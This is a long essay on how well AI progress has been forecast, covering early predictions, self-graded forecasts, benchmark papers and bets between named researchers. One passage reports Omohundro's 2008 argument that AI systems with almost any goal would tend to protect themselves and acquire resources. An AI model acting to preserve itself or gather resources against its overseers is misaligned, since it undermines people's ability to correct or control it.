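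Some experts also expressed doubts at the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and an organiser of the Dartmouth conference, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that his picture of computing was almost completely false. Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually read, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. Most early papers on AI gave no timetable, and Muehlhauser suspects doubters had less reason to write one down.

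After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as coming soon. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow task. At a 1984 panel, senior researchers used the phrase "AI winter" to warn colleagues against repeating the earlier mistake. The MIRI collection has only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three are extrapolations from the growth of computing power.

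On this evidence, the charge of over-promising human-level AI fits some prominent founders over about fifteen years better than it fits the field over its whole history. The lack of public predictions after 1973 is harder to interpret, because researchers who had learned not to make them could still have been hopeful in private. Muehlhauser's study was also short, and he skimmed some of the histories. He guesses that if he had studied the question in the 1960s for more than forty hours, he would have sided with Shannon and Pierce, and that with fewer than fifteen he might have joined the optimists. He acknowledges that he can't know how the arguments would have struck him without hindsight.

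### Five famous predictions

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) first asked how reliable each well-known prediction should have seemed when it appeared, and then how it turned out. Their paper was published before Grace found the spreadsheet error, and it repeats the claim that experts and non-experts make similar predictions.

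In their 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, the organisers thought that ten people working for two months could make significant progress on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. They had built computers and programs, and they broke the problem into sensible parts. Their estimate was very wrong, although Armstrong and colleagues judge that it would have seemed the most reliable one available.

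In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, attacked the field in a tone that made researchers unwilling to listen. He predicted that its optimism would fade, and he explained why computers would struggle with ambiguous language and with context. He was largely right on both, but he wrongly suggested that computers might be near the limit of their abilities. A careful reader at the time would have had good reason to trust the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus.

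John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is a thought experiment about a man who follows written instructions to answer questions in Chinese, a language he does not understand. Searle meant it to show that a computer could behave exactly like a person without understanding anything, so it implies no limit on what machines can do. Armstrong and colleagues nonetheless drew three predictions from the intuitions around it, including that programs built from symbols with suggestive labels would fail. They judged two of the three correct, but they chose the predictions more than thirty years later, when such programs had already declined, so this is weak evidence of foresight.

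Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues found this more convincing as a warning of what could happen than as a claim about what would happen. Omohundro gave no date, so the timing of his prediction can't be judged.

Famous predictions are a biased sample, because experts who fail spectacularly and outsiders who turn out to be right both make good stories. Few people would remember a group of 1960s researchers who had made cautious claims, and Dreyfus would probably not be in the paper if he had been wrong. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, published a book-length attack on AI four years before Dreyfus, but Muehlhauser found its arguments so unpersuasive that he stopped reading after four chapters. A comparison of experts and outsiders that includes Dreyfus and omits Taube makes outsiders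 look better than they were.

Overconfidence also appears where fame plays no part, such as in the forecasts Nicholas Carlini collected from readers. The five cases may therefore reflect a general tendency toward overconfidence, but they can't show how common it was.

The fifth case, Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, suffers less from this problem. Kurzweil is famous, but Armstrong and colleagues split his predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had volunteers assess all of them, including the dull ones. Nine volunteers worked through the statements in random order and made 531 judgements, of which 42% were "true" or "weakly true". Predictions had until 2011 to come true. A second group of volunteers, who did not work in random order, put the figure at 30%, according to *Assessing Kurzweil*. His predictions for 2019 did worse, and *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about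 2019* (2020) reports that more than half were strongly wrong.

Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 and counted 102 of 108 as correct, and later 127 of 147. He rated 89 of the first 108 "entirely correct", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. Generosity probably explains part of the gap between 94% and 42%, but the three totals show that the graders also divided the book differently. One volunteer gave the example of Kurzweil's prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so a failed prediction about roads earned one success out of two. Counting statements also gives easy and bold predictions equal weight.

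### Predictions written to be graded

Some authors now publish predictions that they intend to check later. This removes the worst selection problem, because the list is fixed before anyone knows which predictions will turn out wrong. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with roughly ten predictions for the following year, and the next edition grades them. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if each partly right prediction counts as half.

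Giving half credit for partials matters most for the latest batch, which had two hits, five partials and three misses. It scores 45% with half credit and 20% without. In the editions up to 2024, predictions about companies and products scored highest, at 75% with half credit, while those about investment and geopolitics scored 38%. Many of the misses came true later. For example, a 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model was a miss after one year but has since come true.

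None of these predictions came with a probability, so nobody can compute a Brier score or judge whether 48% is good. The report argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of the predictions concern unlikely events. That is reasonable, but readers still have to guess how unlikely each event was.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, listed on her blog Planned Obsolescence five tasks that she was about 80% sure AI would be able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones to which she gave about 20%. Planned Obsolescence (2026) checked these predictions on 13 August.

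| Task | January forecast | Cotra's ruling in August |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Apparently met |
| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear |
| Make a coherent four-minute video | 80% | Close |
| Make a simple two-hour visual novel | 80% | Probably met |
| Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | 80% | Met |
| Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a new card game | 20% | Not met |
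| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Not met |
| Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | 20% | Not met |
| Make an excellent long text game or visual novel | 20% | Not met |
| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theory journal | 20% | Met "in spirit" |

Cotra concluded that AI was completing tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The ten rulings alone only weakly support that conclusion. If each task was equally likely to be completed at any point in the year, her January probabilities imply that about three of the ten should have been completed by mid-August, and on a generous count four were. Because AI improves during the year, she might have expected more of the successes to come late, which would make four slightly more surprising.

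Her forecast for METR's test of software tasks is a clearer sign. In January she expected that by December the best model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours. According to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a model released in February had reached about 12 hours, and by March her guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours. But METR's estimate for the February model was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the test's tasks were long enough to challenge it.

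### When authors grade themselves

Authors have an interest in how their predictions score, and they know best what they meant. Both can lead them to reinterpret their words after the outcome is known. Cotra's January prediction about research papers required an AI to write a publishable paper from scratch. By August, AI agents had proved or disproved more than a dozen open conjectures, but several people told her that the agents couldn't explain the results well enough to write the paper. She counted the prediction as met in spirit because she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics. Someone who had only the January text could fairly have counted it as unmet.

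Criteria can also change without affecting the verdict. In January Cotra wrote that the AI should match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, but the version she graded in August specifies a top player with fifty hours of practice. AI had met neither criterion. For Pokémon, she argued in August that the fairest way to compare an AI with a child is by how much computation each needs, a standard the January post did not mention.

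The State of AI Report publishes a reason for each verdict, so readers can check its grading, and some of the hits in its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) look generous. In 2021 the report predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the record of 90.88% with a tenth as many parameters. It counted this as a hit when a model reached 89.53% with about a fifth as many. A second hit was for a prediction that AI agents of a certain design would surpass people in rich game environments, because two systems had made "progress in this direction". A third relied partly on a song that had appeared before the start of the deadline year. The fourth prediction was that a large AI company would acquire a chip company. The following edition broadened this to "acquires or builds", although the report states that it never edits a prediction's wording. Counting these four as misses would reduce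 the success rate from 48% to 42%.

The same authors also keep a page of their best predictions, *The Calls We Got Right*, which lists ten hits and one partial hit. Someone who read only that page would see mostly successes, much as a reader of famous predictions does, but the page links to the full list.

Forecasters who grade their own predictions sometimes report unfavourable results. The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*, its detailed 2025 scenario of rapid progress towards superhuman AI. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at only about 65% of the pace the scenario described. Cotra found that her 2026 forecasts had been too slow and that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025. She had entered her forecasts for 2025 in the AI Digest survey, whose organisers judged the outcomes, so she did not grade those herself.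 She had the impression that she had been too pessimistic in earlier years, but she could not check because she had registered no clear predictions.

Outsiders can also supply the probabilities that an author leaves out. In October 2021, the Metaculus question *How many State of AI Report 2021 predictions will be judged true* (2021) invited forecasts of that year's score, and 30 people took part. The State of AI Report later counted four of its eight predictions as correct. Because the report graded its own predictions, forecasters had to allow for lenient grading as well as for progress in AI.

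## Expectations stated in research papers

Even researchers who would never publish a list of predictions write in their papers about what current methods can't do. Researchers introducing a new benchmark almost have to, because readers will ask why the field needs another test.

Most of these papers first appear as *preprints*, which researchers post online before a journal or conference has reviewed them. The server dates each version and keeps the old ones, so anyone can check what the researchers wrote before later results came in. For example, the January 2025 preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) included a forecast for the end of that year. *Nature* published a version in 2026, after the deadline had passed, so only the preprint is evidence of what the team was willing to predict.

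The date printed on a preprint can be wrong, so the server's version history is more reliable. The first version of *ARC-AGI-2*, by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), went online in May, but its title page is dated 30 July, probably because software inserts the day on which it builds the file. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) went online in March but is dated April.

A paper's date, even when correct, is only the latest date on which its authors could have formed the opinions in it. Chollet and colleagues began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021 and were still testing puzzles on volunteers in May 2025, so a remark in the paper could reflect what they thought months earlier. Such remarks rarely include probabilities. Authors also benefit from presenting their test as difficult, since few people would want a benchmark that models are about to pass. A remark that progress will be slow is therefore weaker evidence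 of what they expected than a remark that models may soon pass the test, which goes against their interest.

### MATH and the limits of size

MATH is a set of contest problems on which models later improved faster than the paid forecasters had predicted. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reported scores between 2.9% and 6.9% for GPT-2 and GPT-3, two families of OpenAI language models. On a sample of twenty problems, a student who disliked mathematics scored 40% and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%.

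Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that if scores kept rising with model size at the same rate, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to reach 40% on the MATH benchmark. Going from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters raised GPT-2's score from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, the remaining 33 points would take another 26 tenfold increases, which matches their estimate. The two GPT-3 models give almost the same slope, so the trend was probably real, but the researchers had measured it over little more than one tenfold increase in GPT-2's size. They concluded that strong performance would require "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs".

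Google's Minerva scored 50.3% within sixteen months. The 2021 passage looks badly wrong about timing but more accurate about method, because nobody built a model anywhere near 10³⁵ parameters. The later records also depended on mathematical training data, step-by-step working and a vote among many attempts. It is debatable whether those count as breakthroughs.

Hendrycks and colleagues had tried having GPT-2 work step by step, but this lowered its accuracy from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that early mistakes caused errors in the rest of each solution. They added that worked solutions could in principle raise accuracy once models became more reliable. Steinhardt estimated that training on worked solutions produced a large part of the gain in accuracy between 2022 and 2023.

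Steinhardt co-wrote the paper, and five months later the fast progress that his paid forecasters predicted startled him. So at least one author evidently expected slow progress on MATH by any method, not only from making models bigger.

### Three later benchmarks

Expectations had changed by the time Dan Hendrycks, the first author of the MATH paper, was a senior author of Humanity's Last Exam. The exam contained 3,000 questions from nearly a thousand specialists. OpenAI's o1 scored 9.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.4% on the questions without images.

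Those low scores resulted partly from how the organisers chose the questions. They logged more than 70,000 attempted submissions and sent human reviewers only the roughly 13,000 that leading models had failed to answer correctly. Scores on a test built this way will start near zero however much the models know.

Phan and colleagues thought it "plausible" that models would exceed 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, since earlier benchmarks had gone from near-zero to near-perfect scores in a short time. Their forecast includes a number and a deadline, and it goes against test-makers' usual incentive to present a test as durable. However, the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the exam, has a reason to stress rapid progress because it works on the dangers of advanced AI. A bigger problem is that "plausible" could mean a probability of 20% or 60%. If models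 passed 50% in time, the surprise would be 2.3 bits on the first reading and 0.7 on the second.

*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, a late-2025 survey of benchmarks, reports that current models score below 25% on the exam. But its examples are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024, so the figure doesn't show whether the best systems of December 2025 had reached 50%.

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which François Chollet started in 2019, consist of puzzles that people can solve without specialist knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns one into the other. The best models scored 3.0%, and Chollet and colleagues treated anything below 5% as noise. They designed the puzzles to resist brute-force search but didn't predict when AI would solve them. They also offered $700,000 for an open-source program that reached 85%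 in a contest ending in November 2025. The winner scored 24%. The prize is poor evidence of what they expected, since people sometimes offer prizes for things they don't think will happen soon.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. Two months before the benchmark's release, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC benchmarks, wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that ARC-AGI-3 "requires new AI capabilities to succeed", including exploration, planning and memory. That claim is nearly impossible to refute, because anyone can credit a system that succeeds with the new capabilities. The foundation also wrote in *ARC-AGI-3* that machines able to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were "still well outside our reach". Nobody can grade that claim either, because the foundation set no test for such innovation.

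At release, the best of the leading models scored 0.37%. The foundation gave no forecast for that score, but it expected significant progress in 2026 on *harnesses*, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and plans.

By November 2026, AI models had largely solved both benchmarks. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes results that ARC Prize verified for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, it scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup.

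| Benchmark and first version | Best score at launch | What the authors expected | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, March 2021 | 6.9% | About 10³⁵ parameters for 40% if trends continued; new algorithms probably needed | 50.3% in June 2022, 69.6% in June 2023, above 97% on a 500-problem subset in 2025 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, January 2025 | 9.1%, or 9.4% on text-only questions | Above 50% by the end of 2025 "plausible" | Below 25% in a late-2025 survey that named models from 2024 |
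| ARC-AGI-2, May 2025 | 3.0% | No date or score | 24% in the 2025 contest, 95.8% in November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | 0.37% | Significant progress on harnesses in 2026; no score | 79% with the standard setup and 100% with an adapted one, both in November 2026 |

These four examples were hand-picked and are not a representative sample. People remember the benchmarks that models passed sooner than expected, and a table of those will make authors look too cautious. For several years, the original ARC puzzles would have given a different impression, because progress on them was slow. The winning program scored 20% in 2020, and by early 2024 the record was still only about 34%, although developers had scaled up language models more than ten-thousandfold over that period.

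### Turning a remark into a record

Anyone who wants to compare such remarks across many papers has to decide what each one predicts, much as Armstrong did when he turned public statements into dates. Writing down the choices makes them easier to check. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Copy the exact wording, including any condition attached to it.
2. Take the date of the first version from the server's history.
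3. Note whether the remark specifies a time, a method or a score.
4. Have two people do this independently, preferably without knowing the later results, and publish their disagreements.

The two readers' rate of agreement can be misleading, because if each marks 90% of remarks as having no date, they will agree on 82% of all remarks by chance.

Here is the procedure applied to one sentence from the MATH paper. A Transformer is the type of neural network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3.

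| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wording | "simply using bigger versions of today's Transformers will not solve our task", with the time given as "the foreseeable future" |
| Condition | Current trends continue |
| First version | 5 March 2021 |
| Time | Mentioned, but too vague to check |
| Method | Specified: larger models of the 2021 type |
| Score | None, since "solve" has no threshold |

A strict reader would treat this as a claim about method and not grade it by when models reached some score, though someone who takes "the foreseeable future" to mean at least several years might call it wrong.

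Jack Clark gave the looser reading in his newsletter nine days after the preprint appeared (Clark 2021, *Import AI 240*). He was well informed, having co-chaired that year's AI Index, an annual report on the field. He correctly reported that existing large models couldn't solve MATH, but added that "we're a long, long way from solving it", without stating a condition or mentioning method. Someone who reconstructed the opinion of 2021 from the newsletter would find a firmer forecast than the one in the paper.

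### When the test changes

Even when a remark names a score, that score may not mean the same thing from one year to the next. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath, leading models started below 2%, and by the end of 2024 OpenAI's o3 had solved roughly a quarter of the problems. In July 2025 Epoch AI launched a harder set, Tier 4, on which the best score was about 5%, so plotting these scores as a single series would show a false decline in AI's mathematical ability that year. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised Tier 4 by September 2026.

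*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines how common such breaks are. Fabricio Costa had set out to forecast AI milestones from public data, but concluded that the data couldn't support a forecast without strong extra assumptions. His audit covers 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions, up to 12 August 2026.

One of Costa's tests compares two versions of METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. Using seven models that had taken both versions, he found that a doubling on the old scale corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. If the new version had multiplied every model's result by the same amount, that factor would have been 2. A trend that doubled every six months under the old version would therefore double about every five months under the new one, with no change in the models. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only seven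 models, and his 95% interval runs from 4.3 to 5.9 months.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) in his record came from METR. Results from one set of tasks share its faults, so they don't confirm one another as independent tests would. The percentage is weaker evidence about the field, because he chose many of the systems for an analysis that needed METR's data. He also seems to have counted two METR figures for each of 26 models.

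Small changes in a benchmark's scoring can matter as much as a new version. In ARC-AGI-3, the score for each level is the number of moves a human player needed divided by the number the AI needed, squared, so an AI that takes twice as many moves gets 25%. But the foundation's paper defines the human figure both as the second-best of the ten people tested and as roughly the median player. If the second-best person needs 10 moves and the median person 15, an AI that takes 30 moves would score 11% by the first definition and 25% by the second.

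What a test measures can also change while its questions stay the same. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour code for ARC puzzles without being given it. It took this as a sign that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, and it believes that leading models have been trained on large numbers of similar puzzles. The foundation had an interest in that explanation because it was launching a replacement test. But if the foundation is right, a high score on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026 partly reflects training on similar puzzles, which is not what Chollet and colleagues meant to test in 2025.

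Costa recommends that anyone making a dated forecast state the version of the benchmark, the exact model, its tools and computing budget, and who or what judges the answers. Phan and colleagues' forecast omits most of this. They didn't say whether a model could search the web, whether a score on the text-only questions would count, or which edition of the exam to use, though they planned to keep revising it. So two careful graders could disagree about any system that scored near 50%.

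These details matter less when a forecast is very wrong. Whether a model may run programs could affect how we judge Steinhardt's MATH forecast for 2023, but it hardly matters for an extrapolation that models would need 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%.

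## Bets between named people

In their papers, researchers rarely attach a probability to what they expect. Two people who bet money have to agree on odds, a deadline and usually a way to settle disputes, and the odds imply a probability. That probability lies between the two bettors' own estimates, so it sets an upper bound on one estimate and a lower bound on the other, but doesn't give either exactly.

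### The probability a bet implies

Suppose someone risks an amount *a* to win an amount *b* and thinks they will win with probability *p*. Their average gain is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*a*, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than the break-even value *a*/(*a* + *b*), called the *implied probability*. Someone who cares only about expected money should accept the bet if *p* is above the implied probability and refuse it if *p* is below.

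In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur. They bet on whether AI could, by 2030, autonomously produce number theory papers as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Besiroglu staked $250 on AI and Litt staked $750 against it. The break-even chance of AI succeeding was therefore 25% ($250/$1,000), so Besiroglu should have thought the chance was higher than that and Litt should have thought it was lower.

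Litt's bet is consistent with any probability below 25%, whether 24% or 1%. He wrote at the time that AI was "quite unlikely" to produce such a paper on its own, which hardly narrows the range. A trader who commented on *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), a Manifold market on the same bet, put the probability in the single digits and could have taken Litt's side, as could someone at 24%. People seldom publish the odds they turn down, but if we knew that Litt had also refused to risk nine dollars to win one, we could place his probability between 10% and 25%.

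### Taking a bet and expecting to lose

People can sensibly take a bet that they expect to lose, as one of Besiroglu's earlier bets shows. In April 2022 a writer on LessWrong claimed a better than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, disagreed and offered to bet. They listed seven milestones:

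- more than 80% on every subject in the MMLU exams
- a training run that used 10³⁰ operations or about $1 billion of hardware
- more than 90% on the MATH problems without a calculator
- more than 80% on the hardest programming problems in a benchmark called APPS
- gold at the Mathematical Olympiad
- a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed
- Tesla software that makes fewer than one major driving mistake per 100,000 miles

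Barnett and Besiroglu bet two readers that at most one of these milestones would be reached by a deadline. Tomás B. staked $500 against their $500 with a deadline of 1 January 2026, so he should have thought the probability of reaching at least two by then was above 50%. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500 with a deadline of 1 January 2030, so his probability for that date should have been above 75%.

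Matthew Barnett's side of the 2030 bet was worth taking for anyone who put the chance of two or more milestones below 75%. He wrote that he thought he had a more than 50% chance of losing but took the bet because the odds were still favourable, so his forecast was between 50% and 75%. Someone who knew only which side he took would probably have guessed a much lower figure.

A few months later, after Minerva's jump on MATH, Barnett revised his chances of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. Those are the break-even points, so by his own estimate he would neither gain nor lose money on average from either bet. He explained that he had relied heavily on what other people had written about MATH, including the researchers who introduced it. When he downloaded the problems, he found that many were simple. His bet and the pessimistic passage in the MATH paper are therefore not independent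 evidence of what people expected.

### Conceding before the event

Litt changed his mind in stages. In July 2025, in remarks quoted by Willison, he warned against reading too much into OpenAI's Olympiad result. He wrote that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. By February 2026 he expected to lose the bet, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). In July an AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. Litt called it incredible, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. On 1 August OpenAI announced new results on several long-standing problems. Litt conceded within days, more than three years before the deadline.

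He told Be Giant that he had expected slower progress. In 2025 the models already knew far more mathematics than any person but did not do good research, so he concluded that they lacked some necessary abilities. Some of those abilities turned out to be easier to acquire than he had thought, and others were unnecessary because the models could compensate with strengths people don't have. He had also assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. In August he thought the models could do high-quality work only in a small part of mathematics.

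When Litt conceded, he said the event itself "still has not happened". A *concession* is a bettor's decision to pay because they expect to lose, so it records a new forecast but doesn't resolve the question. Anyone scoring the milestone in August 2026 should have left it open.

A bettor who cares only about money never gains by conceding early, since at worst waiting means paying the same amount later. The difference between winning and losing was $1,000 for Litt, so if he thought he still had a 5% chance of winning, conceding cost him $50 on average. He may have been willing to give that up to settle the matter. His concession suggests he saw little chance of winning, but it doesn't reveal his exact probability.

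Deciding the bet might also have been difficult. Litt was to be the judge, and he has described the standard both as *Annals* quality and as the level of the best few papers of 2025. The terms allowed the AI $100,000 of computation per paper but no detailed mathematical guidance. On Besiroglu's market page, Litt said he understood the bet to require a repeatable ability, though an autonomous proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis should also be enough. He foresaw that AI might write great papers in some parts of number theory and not in others, and said he would lean towards Besiroglu if the case was unclear, which is consistent with his concession.

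In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had got Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Whether this met the bet's terms depends on how much Alpöge guided the models, but the two bettors no longer need to decide.

Barnett conceded his bets in March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Barnett thought any win of his would probably be on a technicality. One of the winners accepted the money but reserved the right to return it if the milestones were not reached. The milestones almost certainly were reached. The bettors had adopted Christiano's criteria for Olympiad gold, which Christiano accepted as met in July 2025, and by then models had scored above 97% on a 500-problem subset of MATH.

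Bettors who concede act against their own interest, unlike those who claim victory. In June 2022 Scott Alexander, the blogger who later graded the 2016 survey of researchers, bet a reader called Vitor $100 at even odds about AI-generated images. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, an AI could draw at least three of five complicated scenes correctly, with ten attempts at each. After three months he announced that he had won, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers objected that details were wrong, a team of professional raters agreed with them, and he withdrew the claim. He declared victory again in 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-4o drew the scenes correctly.

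### Two older bets

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat the AI pioneer John McCarthy in a game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy said that a computer program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. In *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), Levy recalls offering to bet McCarthy £500 that he was wrong. McCarthy took half of the bet, and Donald Michie, who later published the 1972 poll of computer scientists, took the other half. More AI researchers joined the bet later. Levy won it in 1978 by beating the program CHESS 4.7 in Toronto, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*.

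At even odds, the bet implies only that Levy gave the machine less than a 50% chance and his opponents gave it more. But Levy was earning £895 a year, according to *The History of Computer Chess*, so his £500 stake was more than half a year's income. People usually want better than break-even odds to risk that much. Suppose Levy had £1,000, and halving his money would have hurt him as much as doubling it would have pleased him. On a logarithmic scale, losing £500 would have lowered his utility by 1 unit, and winning £500 would have raised it by log₂(1.5), or 0.58 units. He would then have needed to be more than 63% confident of winning, which would put his probability for the machine below 37%. Risk aversion probably affected McCarthy less, since he staked £250 and earned a professor's salary.

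Levy won the bet, but he was wrong about much of what came next. In 1973 he wrote that he would still win if the bet were extended by ten years, which may have been true, and that the idea of a computer world champion belonged in science fiction. After the 1978 match he admitted that his opponent had been far stronger than he had thought possible when he made the bet. A program beat him in 1989, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Someone who expected a computer champion after thirty years would have taken the same side of the ten-year bet as Levy, so the bet alone doesn't show which view he held.

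Ray Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In the test, judges exchange text messages with a computer and with people and try to tell them apart. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out unusually demanding rules. Three judges each interview the computer and three people, for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

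*Bet 1* (2002) gives the stakes as $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. If each man put up half, the implied probability is 50%. This is weaker evidence of what the bettors believed than in Levy's case, because neither man stands to gain money himself and the loser might not much mind where the donation goes.

The bet is still open. In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. An AI might already be able to pass, but before the final session in 2029, a test takes place only if someone calls for it and pays for it. Kurzweil has not tried to win on easy terms. When people claimed in 2014 that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, he published a transcript and found it lacking (Press and Appearances,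 *How hard should the Turing test be?*, 2014).

### Two probabilities and no money

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet no money on whether an AI would win Olympiad gold. They first gave their probabilities as bounds, with Christiano's below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano encouraged Yudkowsky to raise his number in advance if he would want more credit for a success. Christiano then said he would treat Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

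Once both forecasters had fixed their probabilities, it was possible to calculate how strongly each outcome would favour one of them. An outcome favours the forecaster who gave it the higher probability, and the strength of the evidence in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the higher probability divided by the lower.

| Outcome | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Ratio | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 16% | 8% | 2 | 1 bit for Yudkowsky |
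| No gold by 2025 | 84% | 92% | 1.10 | 0.13 bits for Christiano |

Christiano rounded the second figure to an eighth of a bit. If Yudkowsky had stated 33%, he would have gained about 2 bits from a gold, and Christiano would have gained 0.46 bits if there were none.

One such pair of forecasts is unlikely to settle much. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, he could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits. He would need about twenty independent disagreements of this kind to gain one bit on average, which supports Christiano's wish for a larger portfolio of bets.

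A money bet would have recorded even less about their forecasts. Both men should have accepted any bet with an implied probability between 8% and 16%. One reader gave an example in which Christiano stakes 333 units against Yudkowsky's 37, which implies 10%. If they had published only those stakes, we would know that Christiano was below 10% and Yudkowsky above it, but we could not calculate any bits.

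More than three years before the result, Christiano also published estimates of how a gold medal would change his other beliefs. He thought it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt jump in AI's abilities from 30% to 50%. He expected a silver or bronze medal to change neither, because he had given that outcome a chance of around 20%.

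#### A few hours of thought

One reader objected that doubling Yudkowsky's weight after a success would be far too much, since neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Another commenter added that the bet compared a few hours of thinking by each man, while people wanted to know whose general picture of AI was right. Christiano largely agreed with the objection.

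In the comments under Christiano's post, a reader who had served on the jury of a similar contest argued that existing algebra software could probably solve most Olympiad geometry problems once someone translated them into equations. Two such problems are worth 14 of the 42 points. The reader thought a specialised program might have scored 35 on the 2015 paper without being able to solve the hardest problem. Christiano found this plausible, though he thought most years' papers would still contain problems beyond such a program's reach. Part of the disagreement was therefore about which problems the organisers would choose.

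The two forecasts may not span the range of opinion among researchers. One reader believed most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%, and another gave 30%. Christiano guessed most AI academics would agree with him, but he wasn't sure. Domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave 8.6% later that year, which suggests he was roughly right about expert opinion, although he lost the bet.

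### Why people accept or refuse

The stakes in most of these bets are small enough for other motives to matter. Suppose Besiroglu valued the attention from his bet with Litt at $50. He would have gained on average if his chance of winning was above 20%, instead of 25%. If the stakes had been a hundred times larger, $50 of attention would have made almost no difference. One reader who accepted the 2022 offer said they were betting to convince people that they took their own beliefs seriously, and that the money would hardly affect their life. Publicity can also discourage people from betting. Barnett worried that losing would destroy his credibility, although he had never been very confident of winning.

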